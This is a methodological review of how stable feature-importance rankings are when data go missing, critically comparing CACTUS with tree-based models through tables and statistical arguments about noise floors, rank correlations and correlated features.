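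Near-duplicate features probably explain part of CACTUS's advantage. The breast cancer data describe each tumour's size by its radius, perimeter and area, and a tree model can use any of the three. When *The Attribution Impossibility* compared 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area swapped places 48% of the time, even with no values deleted. The Sonar features are similarly related because they measure energy in neighbouring frequency bands. CACTUS scores each feature separately, so a feature's score doesn't depend on whether a model uses a near-duplicate instead.

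The evidence from the five mixed DIGEN datasets is weak because each comparison included three versions of CACTUS but only one of each of its two rivals. If all five were equally stable, at least one version of CACTUS would beat both rivals by chance 60% of the time, and at least one rival 90% of the time.

Chance may also make the versions with 20 categories look steadier than they should. Sonar has 208 records, so 20 equal groups hold about ten records each, and groups that small rarely split evenly between the classes. A feature with no relation to the outcome would therefore score about 0.024 by chance, out of a maximum of 0.1. A useful feature, with class averages half a standard deviation apart, would score only about 0.03. Deleting a fifth of the values would raise the useless feature's average score only slightly, to about 0.027, so a score can stay steady while giving almost no information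 about whether the feature is useful. Random forests also give useless features some importance, so it is hard to say which method benefits more.

Capała and colleagues plot the scores for one DIGEN dataset in full. CACTUS's scores hardly changed when 1% of the data were deleted, and changed noticeably, but not drastically, at higher levels. The random forest's scores had already changed at 1%, and beyond that some moved by more than a third. Gradient boosting behaved much like the random forest, except that the scores of its weaker features were steadier.

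From results like these, they conclude that the leading features of both rival models change drastically with as little as 1% of the data missing. But both models were steady on the accelerometer data, and the forest was also steady on the Higgs data. In a DIGEN dataset, 1% deletion removes ten of the 1,000 values in each column. That should hardly affect what a model learns, so much of the change probably comes from ordinary variation between training runs.

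They also report "similar resilience" in the order of the features, but the August version gives no rank correlations or other figures to support this. Such figures are necessary because a small relative change does not guarantee a stable order.

### Accurate predictions at 50% missing

As more values went missing, CACTUS predicted better than both rivals on more of the 15 datasets. The table gives the number of datasets at each level of missingness.

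| Measure | Complete data | 20% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average accuracy over the two classes) | 10 | not stated | 14 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Recall (share of positive cases found) | 7 | 12 | 14 |

At 50% missingness, CACTUS predicted best on 14 of the 15 datasets, although its importance scores had become too unstable for the group to include in the stability analysis. So CACTUS can keep predicting well after its importance scores have stopped being reliable, and a hospital that monitored only its accuracy would not notice.

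Leaving out the 50% level also makes the averages reflect less missing data. The four remaining levels average 9% missing, and half of them are at 5% or below. The levels in the bladder cancer study average 20%.

### The bladder cancer patients

Andrys-Ölek and colleagues used data from HaBio, a study of people with blood in their urine that ran from 2012 to 2020. They removed the 107 of its 675 patients who had no final diagnosis, leaving 568. The 89 features include 79 urine and blood biomarkers, as well as details such as age, smoking history and diabetes.

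The study compared CACTUS with five models built from decision trees: random forest, AdaBoost, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. It ran the deletion test on all the patients together, then separately on the 438 men and the 130 women.

CACTUS had the lowest mean relative change for men and for women, but came second to random forest for all patients together. This is odd because men make up 77% of the patients. One explanation is that the difference between CACTUS and random forest is small enough to be due to chance.

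On the overlap of the ten leading features, CACTUS came first in all three groups. Random forest and CatBoost were next for all patients and for men. For women, CatBoost did badly, and random forest and LightGBM were next. The published lists for CACTUS and LightGBM give the number of baseline features that remained in the top ten:

| Patients | Model | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
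| All | CACTUS | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| All | LightGBM | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Men | CACTUS | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Men | LightGBM | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Women | CACTUS | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Women | LightGBM | 6 | 5 | 6 |

CACTUS kept more features in all nine comparisons, averaging 8.1 against 6.1. This is the best evidence for CACTUS in either study, but the nine comparisons are not independent, because the combined group consists of the same men and women and each group has only one baseline.

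LightGBM's top-ranked feature was more stable than CACTUS's. LightGBM ranked the protein NSE first for men and haematuria first for women at every level of deletion. CACTUS's top feature for men changed from NSE to FAS, a protein involved in cell death, after 20% deletion, and to a prostate marker after 30%.

Relative change is also more mixed in the separate results by sex. The next table covers the four to six features per model that stayed in the top ten at all four levels.

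| Patients | Model | Mean at 10% | Mean at 20% | Mean at 30% | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CACTUS | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| All | LightGBM | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Men | CACTUS | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Men | LightGBM | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Women | CACTUS | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Women | LightGBM | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

CACTUS has the lower mean over all deletion levels in every group, but at 30% deletion LightGBM was steadier for men and as steady as CACTUS for women. CACTUS's scores for women changed little up to 20% deletion, then changed sharply. Most of the change in CACTUS's scores at 30% reflects their general decline. At that level, CACTUS therefore keeps its advantage in which features make the list but loses its advantage in the size of their scores.

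LightGBM's scores for women rose and fell as more data went missing. Haematuria went from 122.8 to 85.9, then up to 159.9 and down to 80.0. Clusterin, a protein in the urine, went from 35.0 to 41.8, 92.3 and 21.3. A gradual loss of information should not make a score more than double and then fall by three quarters, as clusterin's did. These swings look more like chance, either in which values the experimenters deleted or in how the model trained.

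Repeating the deletions would have settled this, but neither study reports doing so. The results therefore appear to come from a single random deletion at each level of missingness. With 130 women and 89 features, one unlucky deletion could change the list considerably.

### Unequal conditions

The two studies also gave the models different treatment, so their results are not a clean comparison of the models themselves.

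In the January version of the 15-dataset study, Capała and colleagues filled missing values with zeros for the random forest. In the August version, they do not describe how they handled missing values for either comparison model. They took both models' importance scores from scikit-learn, whose standard gradient boosting does not accept missing values, so they must have filled or removed them, and most likely filled them with zeros.

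Filling gaps with zeros would badly distort the breast cancer data. Malignant tumours tend to have larger measurements, so a zero in place of a missing value makes the tumour look tiny and harmless. With 30 features, 26% of patients would have at least one false zero after 1% deletion, and 96% would after 10%. Zeros should do much less harm in the DIGEN data, because the features are normally distributed and their mean is probably zero. CACTUS skipped missing values throughout. Part of its advantage on the breast cancer data may therefore be an advantage over zero filling, and any sensible imputation would reduce that part.

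The bladder cancer study used mean imputation for AdaBoost, while XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost can handle missing values directly. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues describe no treatment of missing values for random forest, the only model that beat CACTUS. Direct handling may not be the best option for the three models that allow it. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, it distorted XGBoost's Shapley values more than mean imputation did, so LightGBM might have done better after a good imputation. The top and bottom of LightGBM's ranking might not have changed much, though. In the dementia study, *ITU-DESC*, the leading features stayed at the top under either treatment, and features such as left-hand grip strength stayed near the bottom.

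The type of importance score also differed between models. CACTUS used differences in probability, random forest and AdaBoost used impurity reduction, and XGBoost and LightGBM used gain. For CatBoost, Andrys-Ölek and colleagues describe a score based on how much the model's loss rises without the feature. If two features carry the same information, removing just one of them hardly raises the loss, so both score close to zero. Their relative changes can then be very large, which would make CatBoost look unstable because of its score. Calculating permutation importance for all six models on the same intact records would have removed this difference.

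The baseline data also had missing values, which complicates the comparison further. If the experimenters deleted 30% of the remaining values, the biomarker columns with the fewest original gaps (3%) ended up with 32% missing, and those with the most (24%) ended up with 47% missing. That 47% is close to the level that the earlier study excluded as too unstable.

The developers' involvement matters because a comparison like this requires many choices, such as which version of CACTUS to use and how to handle missing values for the models it is compared with. Tworek and Sousa co-wrote both studies, and the bladder cancer study has three authors who work for Randox Laboratories, a diagnostics company. None of this makes the results wrong, but the group provides CACTUS only on request, which makes the results harder for others to check.

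### Deletion experiments by other groups

Independent experiments have so far focused on imputation methods and do not include CACTUS. They can still show how much of the instability in rankings comes from how missing values are handled.

The most thorough comparison is *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, by Golchian and Wright. They trained XGBoost and a linear model on simulated tables under all three missingness mechanisms. They mainly tested whether a 95% confidence interval for a feature's importance contains the correct value about 95% of the time. They took the correct value from 10,000 runs without missing data.

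To build an interval, they trained the model $k$ times on resampled records, which gave importance scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ with average $\bar{s}$:

$$\bar{s} \pm t\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{k} + c\right)\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(s_j - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, and $c$ is the number of test records divided by the number of training records. The term $c$ corrects for the many records that the resampled tables share, which make the $k$ scores too similar. If each model is tested on the records left out of its bootstrap sample (a random draw with replacement), $c$ is about 0.37, and with 15 models the correction makes the interval about two and a half times as wide. Without the correction, the intervals missed the correct value far too often, even on complete data.

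Mean filling gave particularly poor intervals for permutation importance and Shapley values. For XGBoost's permutation importance, the intervals narrowed as more values went missing, even though the scores moved further from the truth. With 10% of values missing, MissForest came close to the results for complete data, but it did worse at higher levels.

MICE did best in most cases, because the differences between its filled tables widen the interval. Its intervals sometimes contained the correct value more often than those from complete data. Golchian and Wright explain that MICE overestimates the uncertainty while resampling underestimates it, so the two errors can cancel. They warn that the errors may not cancel in practice.

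With a linear outcome, mean filling understated importance and MissForest overstated it, whichever model was then fitted. Results were similar across the three missingness mechanisms, although the intervals could be worse when values were missing not at random. In these simulations, the filling method affected the accuracy of the importance scores more than the model did, which is a reason to doubt any ranking of models that does not hold the filling method constant.

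Vo and colleagues measured how the error in Shapley values grows with each level of deletion. Their diabetes data show the clearest trend:

| Share missing | XGBoost with gaps | Lowest error among six imputation methods | Highest error among six imputation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 40% | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 60% | 0.142 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| 80% | 0.224 | 0.048 | 0.058 |

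The errors roughly tripled between 20% and 80% missing. The choice of imputation method made little difference, and at 80% missing, mean filling (0.049) did slightly better than MICE (0.051). On the California housing data, by contrast, XGBoost's error was about 0.35 at every level, and DIMV's rose only from 0.054 to 0.073. So how quickly explanations get worse depends on the dataset, and a single dataset such as the bladder cancer data is a poor basis for general conclusions.

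As in the California data, the gap between XGBoost and the imputation methods combines a change of model with a change in how missing values are handled. The rise within each column is better evidence. It is also unclear which dataset the experiment used. Vo and colleagues list 768 patients and eight features, but the feature names in their results match another diabetes dataset with 442 patients.

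They also describe a 2021 study in which Payrovnaziri and colleagues predicted deaths among heart attack patients and found that MICE gave more stable feature rankings than filling gaps with the mean or with values from similar patients.

*Statistical learning to identify and characterise neurodevelopmental outcomes at 2 years* illustrates how misleading a change in importance can be. The study compared a random forest's importance scores on complete and imputed data for children born preterm in England and Wales, without deleting any values. About 13,000 children, or 47.7%, had at least one missing value. The features with the most missing values, maternal ethnicity and a health score taken five minutes after birth, had 10% missing, and their importance changed relatively little. The largest changes were in two kinds of brain injury, bleeding and cysts, which had no missing values.

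The researchers suggest that the cause could be randomness in the forest or in cross-validation, or the very small number of cases in one of the groups they compared. Imputed data also gave better predictions for children in Wales, who were not in the training data, with a balanced accuracy of 0.468 against 0.408 for complete data. If the complete data contained only children with no missing values, the model trained on them learned from about half as many children, and a smaller sample can change the importance of any feature, even one with no missing values.

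## Comparing methods on datasets with few features

Random forest and gradient boosting most clearly outperformed CACTUS on the accelerometer data, which have the fewest features (four) and the most records (102,000) of the 15 datasets. Their importance scores stayed stable, while those from CACTUS did not. Capała and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features, which they consider unfavourable to CACTUS, and the large number of records, which helps the tree models.

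They first offer this explanation for CACTUS's lower accuracy on the same data. It is plausible there, because CACTUS multiplies the evidence from separate features and four features provide little evidence. It is a much weaker explanation for unstable importance scores.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Accelerometer* (2023), the experimenters put weights on the blades of a cooling fan in three arrangements, ran it at 17 speeds, and recorded its vibration along three axes every 20 milliseconds for a minute at each setting. The features are the three vibration readings and the fan's speed, and the task is to tell the normal arrangement of weights from the others. The full dataset has 153,000 records. The study's 102,000 are exactly two thirds of that, so Capała and colleagues may have left out one arrangement, although they describe using all three.

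### Four features or 100,000 records

We can't tell from one dataset whether the features or the records made the difference. The other 14 don't help much because they leave gaps where a comparison would be useful.

| Features | 1,000 records or fewer | About 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No dataset | Accelerometer: both tree models steady, CACTUS unstable |
| 10 | Ten DIGEN datasets: CACTUS steadier on three, mixed results on five, every method unstable on two | No dataset |
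| 28 to 60 | Ionosphere, Sonar, breast cancer: CACTUS steadier | Higgs: random forest steady, some versions of CACTUS close behind, gradient boosting worse |

In the right-hand column, the number of records is almost constant while the number of features falls from 28 to four. Gradient boosting was stable only with four features, so a large number of records was not enough. Having few features may help tree models, since a forest of a given size then uses each feature in more splits and averages its score over more of them. But one dataset contains simulated particle decays and the other contains measurements of a fan, and any difference between them could explain the result.

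Part of the explanation cannot be right for CACTUS. CACTUS scores each feature separately, so having few features cannot make any individual score less stable.

More records should also make CACTUS steadier. Capała and colleagues give a formula for how far the share of one class in a category strays from one half by chance. With two classes, $N$ records and $n$ equally full categories, the standard deviation is

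$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n}{4N}}$$

With 20 categories, the noise under the paper's formula is 0.155 for the 208 records in Sonar and 0.007 for the accelerometer data. CACTUS failed on the accelerometer data even though this noise was about 22 times lower there than on Sonar, where it won.

Fan speed is a more likely cause. The experimenters recorded 3,000 readings at every speed for every arrangement of weights, so each speed is equally common in both classes, and the CACTUS score for speed on complete data should be zero or very close to it. Unlike CACTUS, a tree can still use speed in combination with vibration, because a wobble that is normal at full speed may be abnormal at a low one.

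A score of zero at baseline inflates the relative importance change. Deleting 20% of the values would raise the score for fan speed by chance to about 0.002, a change too small to notice on a plot. But when a feature starts at exactly zero, its mean relative change over the five levels in the stability analysis is always 1.25, however small the later scores are. If the other three features did not change, the mean for the whole model would be 0.31. With the noise growing as expected at higher levels, the standard deviation would be 0.63. In a model with 30 features instead of four, the same useless feature would give a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

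This would make CACTUS look unstable on the accelerometer data even if its three useful scores stayed the same. Whether this explains the whole result depends on the scores of the vibration readings, which could also be close to zero.

The data are less varied than the number of records suggests. All 3,000 readings at one setting come from the same minute of the same fan, so the data contain 34 short recordings if the study used two arrangements, and 51 if it used all three. Random deletion removes a few readings from every recording but doesn't remove any recording entirely. A hospital table with 100,000 different patients would be a much more varied test.

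### Short rankings

Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a useless feature cannot inflate it in this way. But with few features, it can take only a few values. Kendall's tau compares the number of feature pairs that kept their order with the number that reversed it. Four features form six pairs, so tau can take only seven values. Four features also have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the baseline exactly.

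| Tau with four features | Number of orders | Chance of this value or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 17% |
| 0.33 | 5 | 38% |
| 0.00 | 6 | 63% |
| −0.33 | 5 | 83% |
| −0.67 | 3 | 96% |
| −1.00 | 1 | 100% |

With four features, one random ranking in six has a tau of 0.67 or higher, so a tau of 0.67 is much weaker evidence of stability than it would be in a long list. Only perfect agreement is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. No result is significant at that level in a two-sided test, because it also counts a complete reversal as extreme.

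Small changes in the ranking also lower tau more when there are few features. If two neighbouring features have almost the same score and swap places, tau falls from 1 to 0.67 with four features but only to 0.96 with ten.

| Features | Pairs | Tau after one neighbouring swap | Standard deviation of tau for random orders | Tau needed to pass a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
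| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.995 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 89 | 3,916 | 0.9995 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Spearman's rho behaves similarly. One neighbouring swap lowers it to 0.80 with four features and to 0.99 with ten.

The last column of the table sets a low threshold. Passing it shows only that the new ranking is related to the old one, and a clinician would want much closer agreement. With 89 features, a ranking can easily pass and still be far too unstable to use.

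Repeating the deletion does not fully solve the problem of short lists. Suppose a model ranks four features and, as soon as any values go missing, switches to a single order unrelated to the baseline. That order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the baseline, and if it does, all of a hundred repetitions will match. Repetition shows how consistent the rankings are after deletion, but with only four features, they could still all match the baseline by chance.

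### A top ten from ten features

Top-k overlap, the share of leading features that two lists have in common, becomes meaningless when $k$ reaches the number of features. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues use the top ten, which suits their 89 features. A DIGEN dataset has only ten features, so every top ten contains all of them and the overlap is always 100%. The accelerometer data have fewer than ten features, so a top ten can't be computed.

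Two random lists of $k$ features out of $p$ share an average fraction $k/p$ of their members, so the same overlap means something different in each dataset. For top-ten lists, this average is 36% in the Higgs data (28 features), 33% in the breast cancer data (30), 17% in the Sonar data (60) and 11% in the bladder cancer data (89). An overlap of 40% would be barely better than chance in the Higgs data and clearly better in the bladder cancer data.

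An example from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, shows the effect within a single dataset. A selection method runs twice on ten features and adds them in these orders:

- Run 1: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
- Run 2: 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

The table compares the plain overlap with Kuncheva's index, which subtracts the overlap expected by chance, at each length of list.

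| Length of list, $k$ | Shared features | Overlap | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 0.58 |
| 7 | 6 | 86% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 89% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | Undefined |

From $k = 5$ onwards, the overlap keeps rising while the index keeps falling. At nine features, the overlap of 89% is slightly worse than chance, because each list leaves out one feature and the two lists leave out different ones. At ten features, the formula divides zero by zero. Kuncheva suggests setting the index to 0 in that case, since a list of all the features gives no information about stability. The measure that Nogueira and colleagues derived for lists of varying length is also undefined in that case.

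Correcting for chance makes the index average zero for random lists, but with few features the index can still take only a few values. If the analyst compares the top two of four features, Kuncheva's index can only be −1, 0 or 1, and one in six pairs of random lists scores 1. With the top five of ten, four shared features give an index of 0.60, and random lists do at least that well about one time in ten. In the bladder cancer data, LightGBM kept six of its top ten features after 30% deletion, which gives a lower index of 0.55, but random lists would share six or more only about once in 16,000 tries. The result with ten features is therefore weaker evidence of stability despite its higher index, because random lists match it far more often.

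Andrys-Ölek and colleagues also average the relative change of the ten leading features, which has the same problem. In the bladder cancer data, this average covers the most important ninth of the features. In a DIGEN dataset, it would cover all of them, including any that hardly matter.

### How uncertain the spread is

Capała and colleagues judge stability partly by the standard deviation of relative importance change, and a standard deviation from a few values is itself very uncertain. The guide to measurement uncertainty from JCGM (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, gives an approximation for $n$ independent values from a normal distribution. The relative error of their standard deviation is about

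$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

The last column below shows what this means for an estimated spread of 0.30.

| Independent values | Relative error of the spread | 95% confidence interval for a spread of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 0.17 to 1.12 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| 60 | 9% | 0.25 to 0.37 |

An analyst can tell a low spread from a high one on a dataset with 60 features, such as Sonar, but not on one with four, where the same estimate is compatible with either.

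The accelerometer result rests on 16 values for each model, from four features at four levels of deletion, but the levels are not independent. Every change for a feature uses the same baseline score, so an unusually high baseline makes the feature appear to fall at all four levels. Even if the scores at the different levels were independent noise of equal size, the changes from the shared baseline would have a correlation of 0.5 before taking absolute values. A steady decline as data go missing makes the levels even more dependent. If the values are normally distributed, the error is therefore probably between the 18% expected from 16 independent values and 41%.

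Relative changes are not normally distributed, because they have a long tail. For an exponential distribution, which has a similar shape, the relative error of the standard deviation in large samples is about twice that for a normal distribution.

JCGM advises checking to what extent repeated measurements are "completely independent repetitions of the measurement procedure". If zeroing an instrument is part of the procedure, the guide advises zeroing it again for every repetition. The baseline run serves as the zero in a deletion test, so repeating the deletions against the same baseline does not repeat the whole measurement.

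### Scores that add up to one

Another complication in the comparison on the accelerometer data is that the tree scores from scikit-learn add up to one and the CACTUS scores do not. This matters most when there are few features. If one feature's share rises by 0.12, the other shares must fall by a total of 0.12, which is an average of 0.04 each with four features and about 0.001 each with 89. With two features, each share is one minus the other, so the second score contains no extra information.

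Suppose all features start with equal scores, then one score doubles and the rest stay the same. The table shows the mean and spread of relative change, using one level of missing data besides the baseline, before and after scaling the scores to add up to one.

| Features | Mean, raw scores | Mean, shares | Spread, raw scores | Spread, shares | Change in each unaffected feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
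| 4 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 89 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With 89 features, the three unaffected features that an analyst looks at seem stable, as they should. With four features, the three unaffected ones seem to lose about a fifth of their importance, and a reader might try to explain why vibration along one axis matters less even though nothing about it has changed.

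Scaling also makes the instability look more evenly distributed. The raw scores of the four features have a spread well above their mean, which correctly suggests that only one feature moved. The shares have a higher mean and a much lower spread, as if all four had moved. A reader who applies the three cases that Capała and colleagues use to interpret the mean and spread could therefore draw different conclusions from the same event, depending on whether the software scales its scores.

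This effect does not change the ranks. To compare the sizes of the importance scores, the analyst can either scale every model's scores or leave them all raw. With few features, it is worth reporting both.

### Making fair comparisons

The simplest remedy for a dataset with four features is to plot every feature. Four features at five levels of missing data give 20 scores per model, which fit in a small table, so there is little reason to summarise them with a mean and a standard deviation. Capała and colleagues give the scores for every dataset in compressed form in their supplementary material. For the accelerometer data, a full plot would show whether CACTUS's three vibration scores changed or whether fan speed, with a score near zero, produced most of the apparent instability.

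An analyst who still wants a single number can compare it with its **exact null distribution**, meaning the full set of results that random rankings would give. For tau with up to eight features, a computer can list all the orders (40,320 for eight) and count how many agree with the baseline at least as well as the observed ranking. For longer lists, a large random sample of orders is enough. For the overlap of two top-$k$ lists, the chance of sharing exactly $r$ features is

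$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{p-k}{k-r}}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

A report could state that a random ranking of four features has a 17% chance of reaching a tau of 0.67 or higher, which is much harder to misread than the tau alone.

For comparisons between datasets, $k$ should be a fixed fraction of the features. The top fifth is two features out of ten, six out of 30 or 18 out of 89, and the expected overlap by chance is about 20% each time. The results are still less precise with fewer features. The overlap of random lists has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points with ten features, 15 with 30 and 9 with 89. With four features, a fifth rounds to a single feature, so the overlap is either 0% or 100%. A hospital that can afford a panel of ten tests should still look at the top ten, because its decision depends on that number.

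None of this separates the effect of few features from the effect of many records, but an experiment with random subsets of features could. The Higgs data have 28 features, so one could draw 50 random sets of four features, 50 of eight and 50 of 16, and run the deletion test on each set with the same 100,000 records and the same deleted values. Only the number of features would change systematically. A second series could keep all 28 features and use 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records.

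The result for CACTUS is partly predictable because CACTUS scores features one at a time, so its mean relative change, averaged over many random subsets, must equal the mean for all 28 features. If Capała and colleagues' explanation is right, the effect must come from the tree models becoming more stable as the number of features falls.

Such an experiment should account for related features and for overlap between feature sets. Seven of the Higgs features are calculated from the other 21, and a random set of four contains fewer closely related features than the full table does. Tree models divide credit between related features somewhat arbitrarily, so they might look steadier in small sets because those sets have less redundancy. Drawing some sets that deliberately keep related features together would test this explanation. Two random sets of 16 features from the 28 share about nine, so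 the results from 50 such sets are far from independent.

An easier test in the other direction would be to repeat the comparison on 1,000 randomly chosen accelerometer records. This would provide the small dataset with four features that is missing so far. If the tree models' rankings stayed stable, the number of records could not be the main reason for their success.

Results from datasets with very different numbers of features **should not go into one average**. Swapping two neighbouring features gives a tau of 0.67 in a four-feature dataset and almost 1 in an 89-feature dataset, so the average of 0.83 describes neither. The four-feature dataset also contributes most of the noise, since the variance of tau for random orders is 46 times as large with four features as with 89. Nogueira and colleagues warn that overlap without chance correction is not comparable between settings, and they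 designed their significance test for two methods on the same dataset.

It is safer to compare the methods within each dataset and then count the results. CACTUS had six clear wins and two clear losses. If each result were a coin toss, it would win at least six of eight about 14% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. On the small datasets, it won all six clear results, which would happen less than 2% of the time with coin tosses. But the datasets were divided by size after the results were known, and three of the six wins come from the same synthetic collection.

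## Separating the effect of missing data from retraining noise

As far as the two CACTUS studies report, the published comparisons use one baseline model and one retrained model per missingness level. But most training procedures involve chance. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the records, and a neural network starts from random weights. Training such a model twice on the same table with different random seeds therefore produces different importance scores. The size of this difference is the **noise floor**. If a score typically changes by 8% between two trainings on the same data, an 8% change after deleting 10% of the values is not evidence that the missing values had any effect.

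### Measuring the floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, showed how a noise floor can change a conclusion. Patel kept a trained random forest fixed, rounded people's ages to a few coarse values in six different ways, and measured how far the local score for age moved. The scores came from a sampling version of SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction. Patel measured the floor by rerunning both methods on the original ages with new seeds. SHAP's typical change exceeded its floor all six times, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's scores also moved all six times, and without the floor all six changes would have counted as positive results, but only two exceeded it.

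A low ratio of change to floor may mean that the method is robust, or that it is so noisy that its floor hides a real effect. After normalisation, LIME's floor was about five times as high as SHAP's, so a report should give the floor as well as the ratio.

Sharing seeds can also lower the ratio. Patel used the same seed before and after rounding but different seeds for the floor, and one of LIME's ratios was only 0.06. As Patel points out, the effect was small compared with the variation between runs but may still exist. A deletion test that uses one seed at every level has the same problem to a lesser degree, because deleting a few values can change an early split and everything that follows from it.

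Retraining alone changes importance rankings much more in some models than in others. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) retrained models on data from elite football and found an average Spearman correlation between rankings of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. If the correlation were 0.91 after deleting data, retraining noise could therefore explain it for the neural network but not for the random forest. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), retraining the network sometimes moved even the molecules with the best average ranks towards the middle of the list of 351.

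Rerunning a method with a new seed does not always reveal how noisy its rankings are. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) selected features with a neural network and with a t-test. Across seeds, the network's selections agreed no better than random ones, while the t-test chose the same features every time. The t-test has no random step, so it would do this even if its choices were unreliable. CACTUS's scoring formula has no random step either, and XGBoost is deterministic unless the analyst makes it sample rows or columns. For such methods, changing the seed changes nothing, so the seed floor is zero and any change caused by missing data exceeds it, however small.

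The remedy is to resample the records too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads did this in *The Attribution Impossibility* by training 50 deterministic XGBoost models, each on a different 80% of the breast cancer records. Of the 435 feature pairs, 45 were unstable, meaning their order flipped more than 10% of the time. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) also measured the two sources of variation separately, scoring candidate features 20 times with new forest seeds and 20 times on random 80% subsamples. With subsamples, real differences between features accounted for only 33% to 39% of the variance in the established scores and 55% of the variance in the score the study proposes.

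Subsampling is also a useful control for a deletion test. Dropping 10% of the patients leaves each column with as many values as deleting 10% of the values at random. If both change the ranking equally, the change probably comes mostly from having less data rather than from how the model treats gaps.

Explanation methods that rely on sampling add a third source of noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* varied the seeds of the model and the explainer separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer did on the datasets with 392 and 988 records, while the explainer caused more on those with about 45,000. The bladder cancer data include only 568 patients, so retraining should matter more there.

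### Why correlated features make it worse

A model can rely on either of two correlated features, and Caraker and colleagues prove that this limits what any ranking can do. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is **stable** if it stays the same whichever of the retrained models the analyst looks at.
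- It is **complete** if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

Suppose one model gives a tumour's perimeter more importance than its area, and another gives area more. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say perimeter above area. A stable ranking must then use that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

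The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the "Rashomon property". They derive it for cases where the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure involves chance and treats all features alike. Then for every model that ranks perimeter above area, there is an equally accurate model that ranks area above perimeter.

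Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to make their order flip. In data on Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, yet their order never flipped, because age is about three times as important. The proof also depends almost entirely on the assumption that features are interchangeable, because once two models disagree about the order of a pair, it is obvious that no fixed order can match both. An analyst needs to know how often the models disagree.

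For that, let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two features' importance scores over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gap. If the gap is normally distributed, a single model reverses the average order with probability

$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% if the features are equally important on average, 16% if the gap equals its standard deviation, and 2% if it is twice as large. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5. Below that it predicted 40% on average, while the observed rate was 18%.

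Missing values can raise the flip rate by narrowing the gap between two features' scores and by adding noise. Suppose the gap is 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives a flip rate of 2%. If deletion shrinks all scores by 30% and raises the standard deviation to 0.012, the gap falls to 0.014 and the flip rate rises to 12%.

Boosted trees are especially prone to this. Once the first tree has split on perimeter, later trees fit the remaining errors, and area has little left to explain. Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of its twin, where $\rho$ is their correlation. When $\rho$ is 0.9, this ratio is 5.3, which is far too high in practice. In simulations, the favoured feature had about 2.0 times as many splits as its twin with one-split trees, and 1.3 times as many with trees three levels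 deep. The trees of a random forest don't build on each other, so the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. This may partly explain why random forest did better than the boosted models in the bladder cancer study.

### How common flips are

To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

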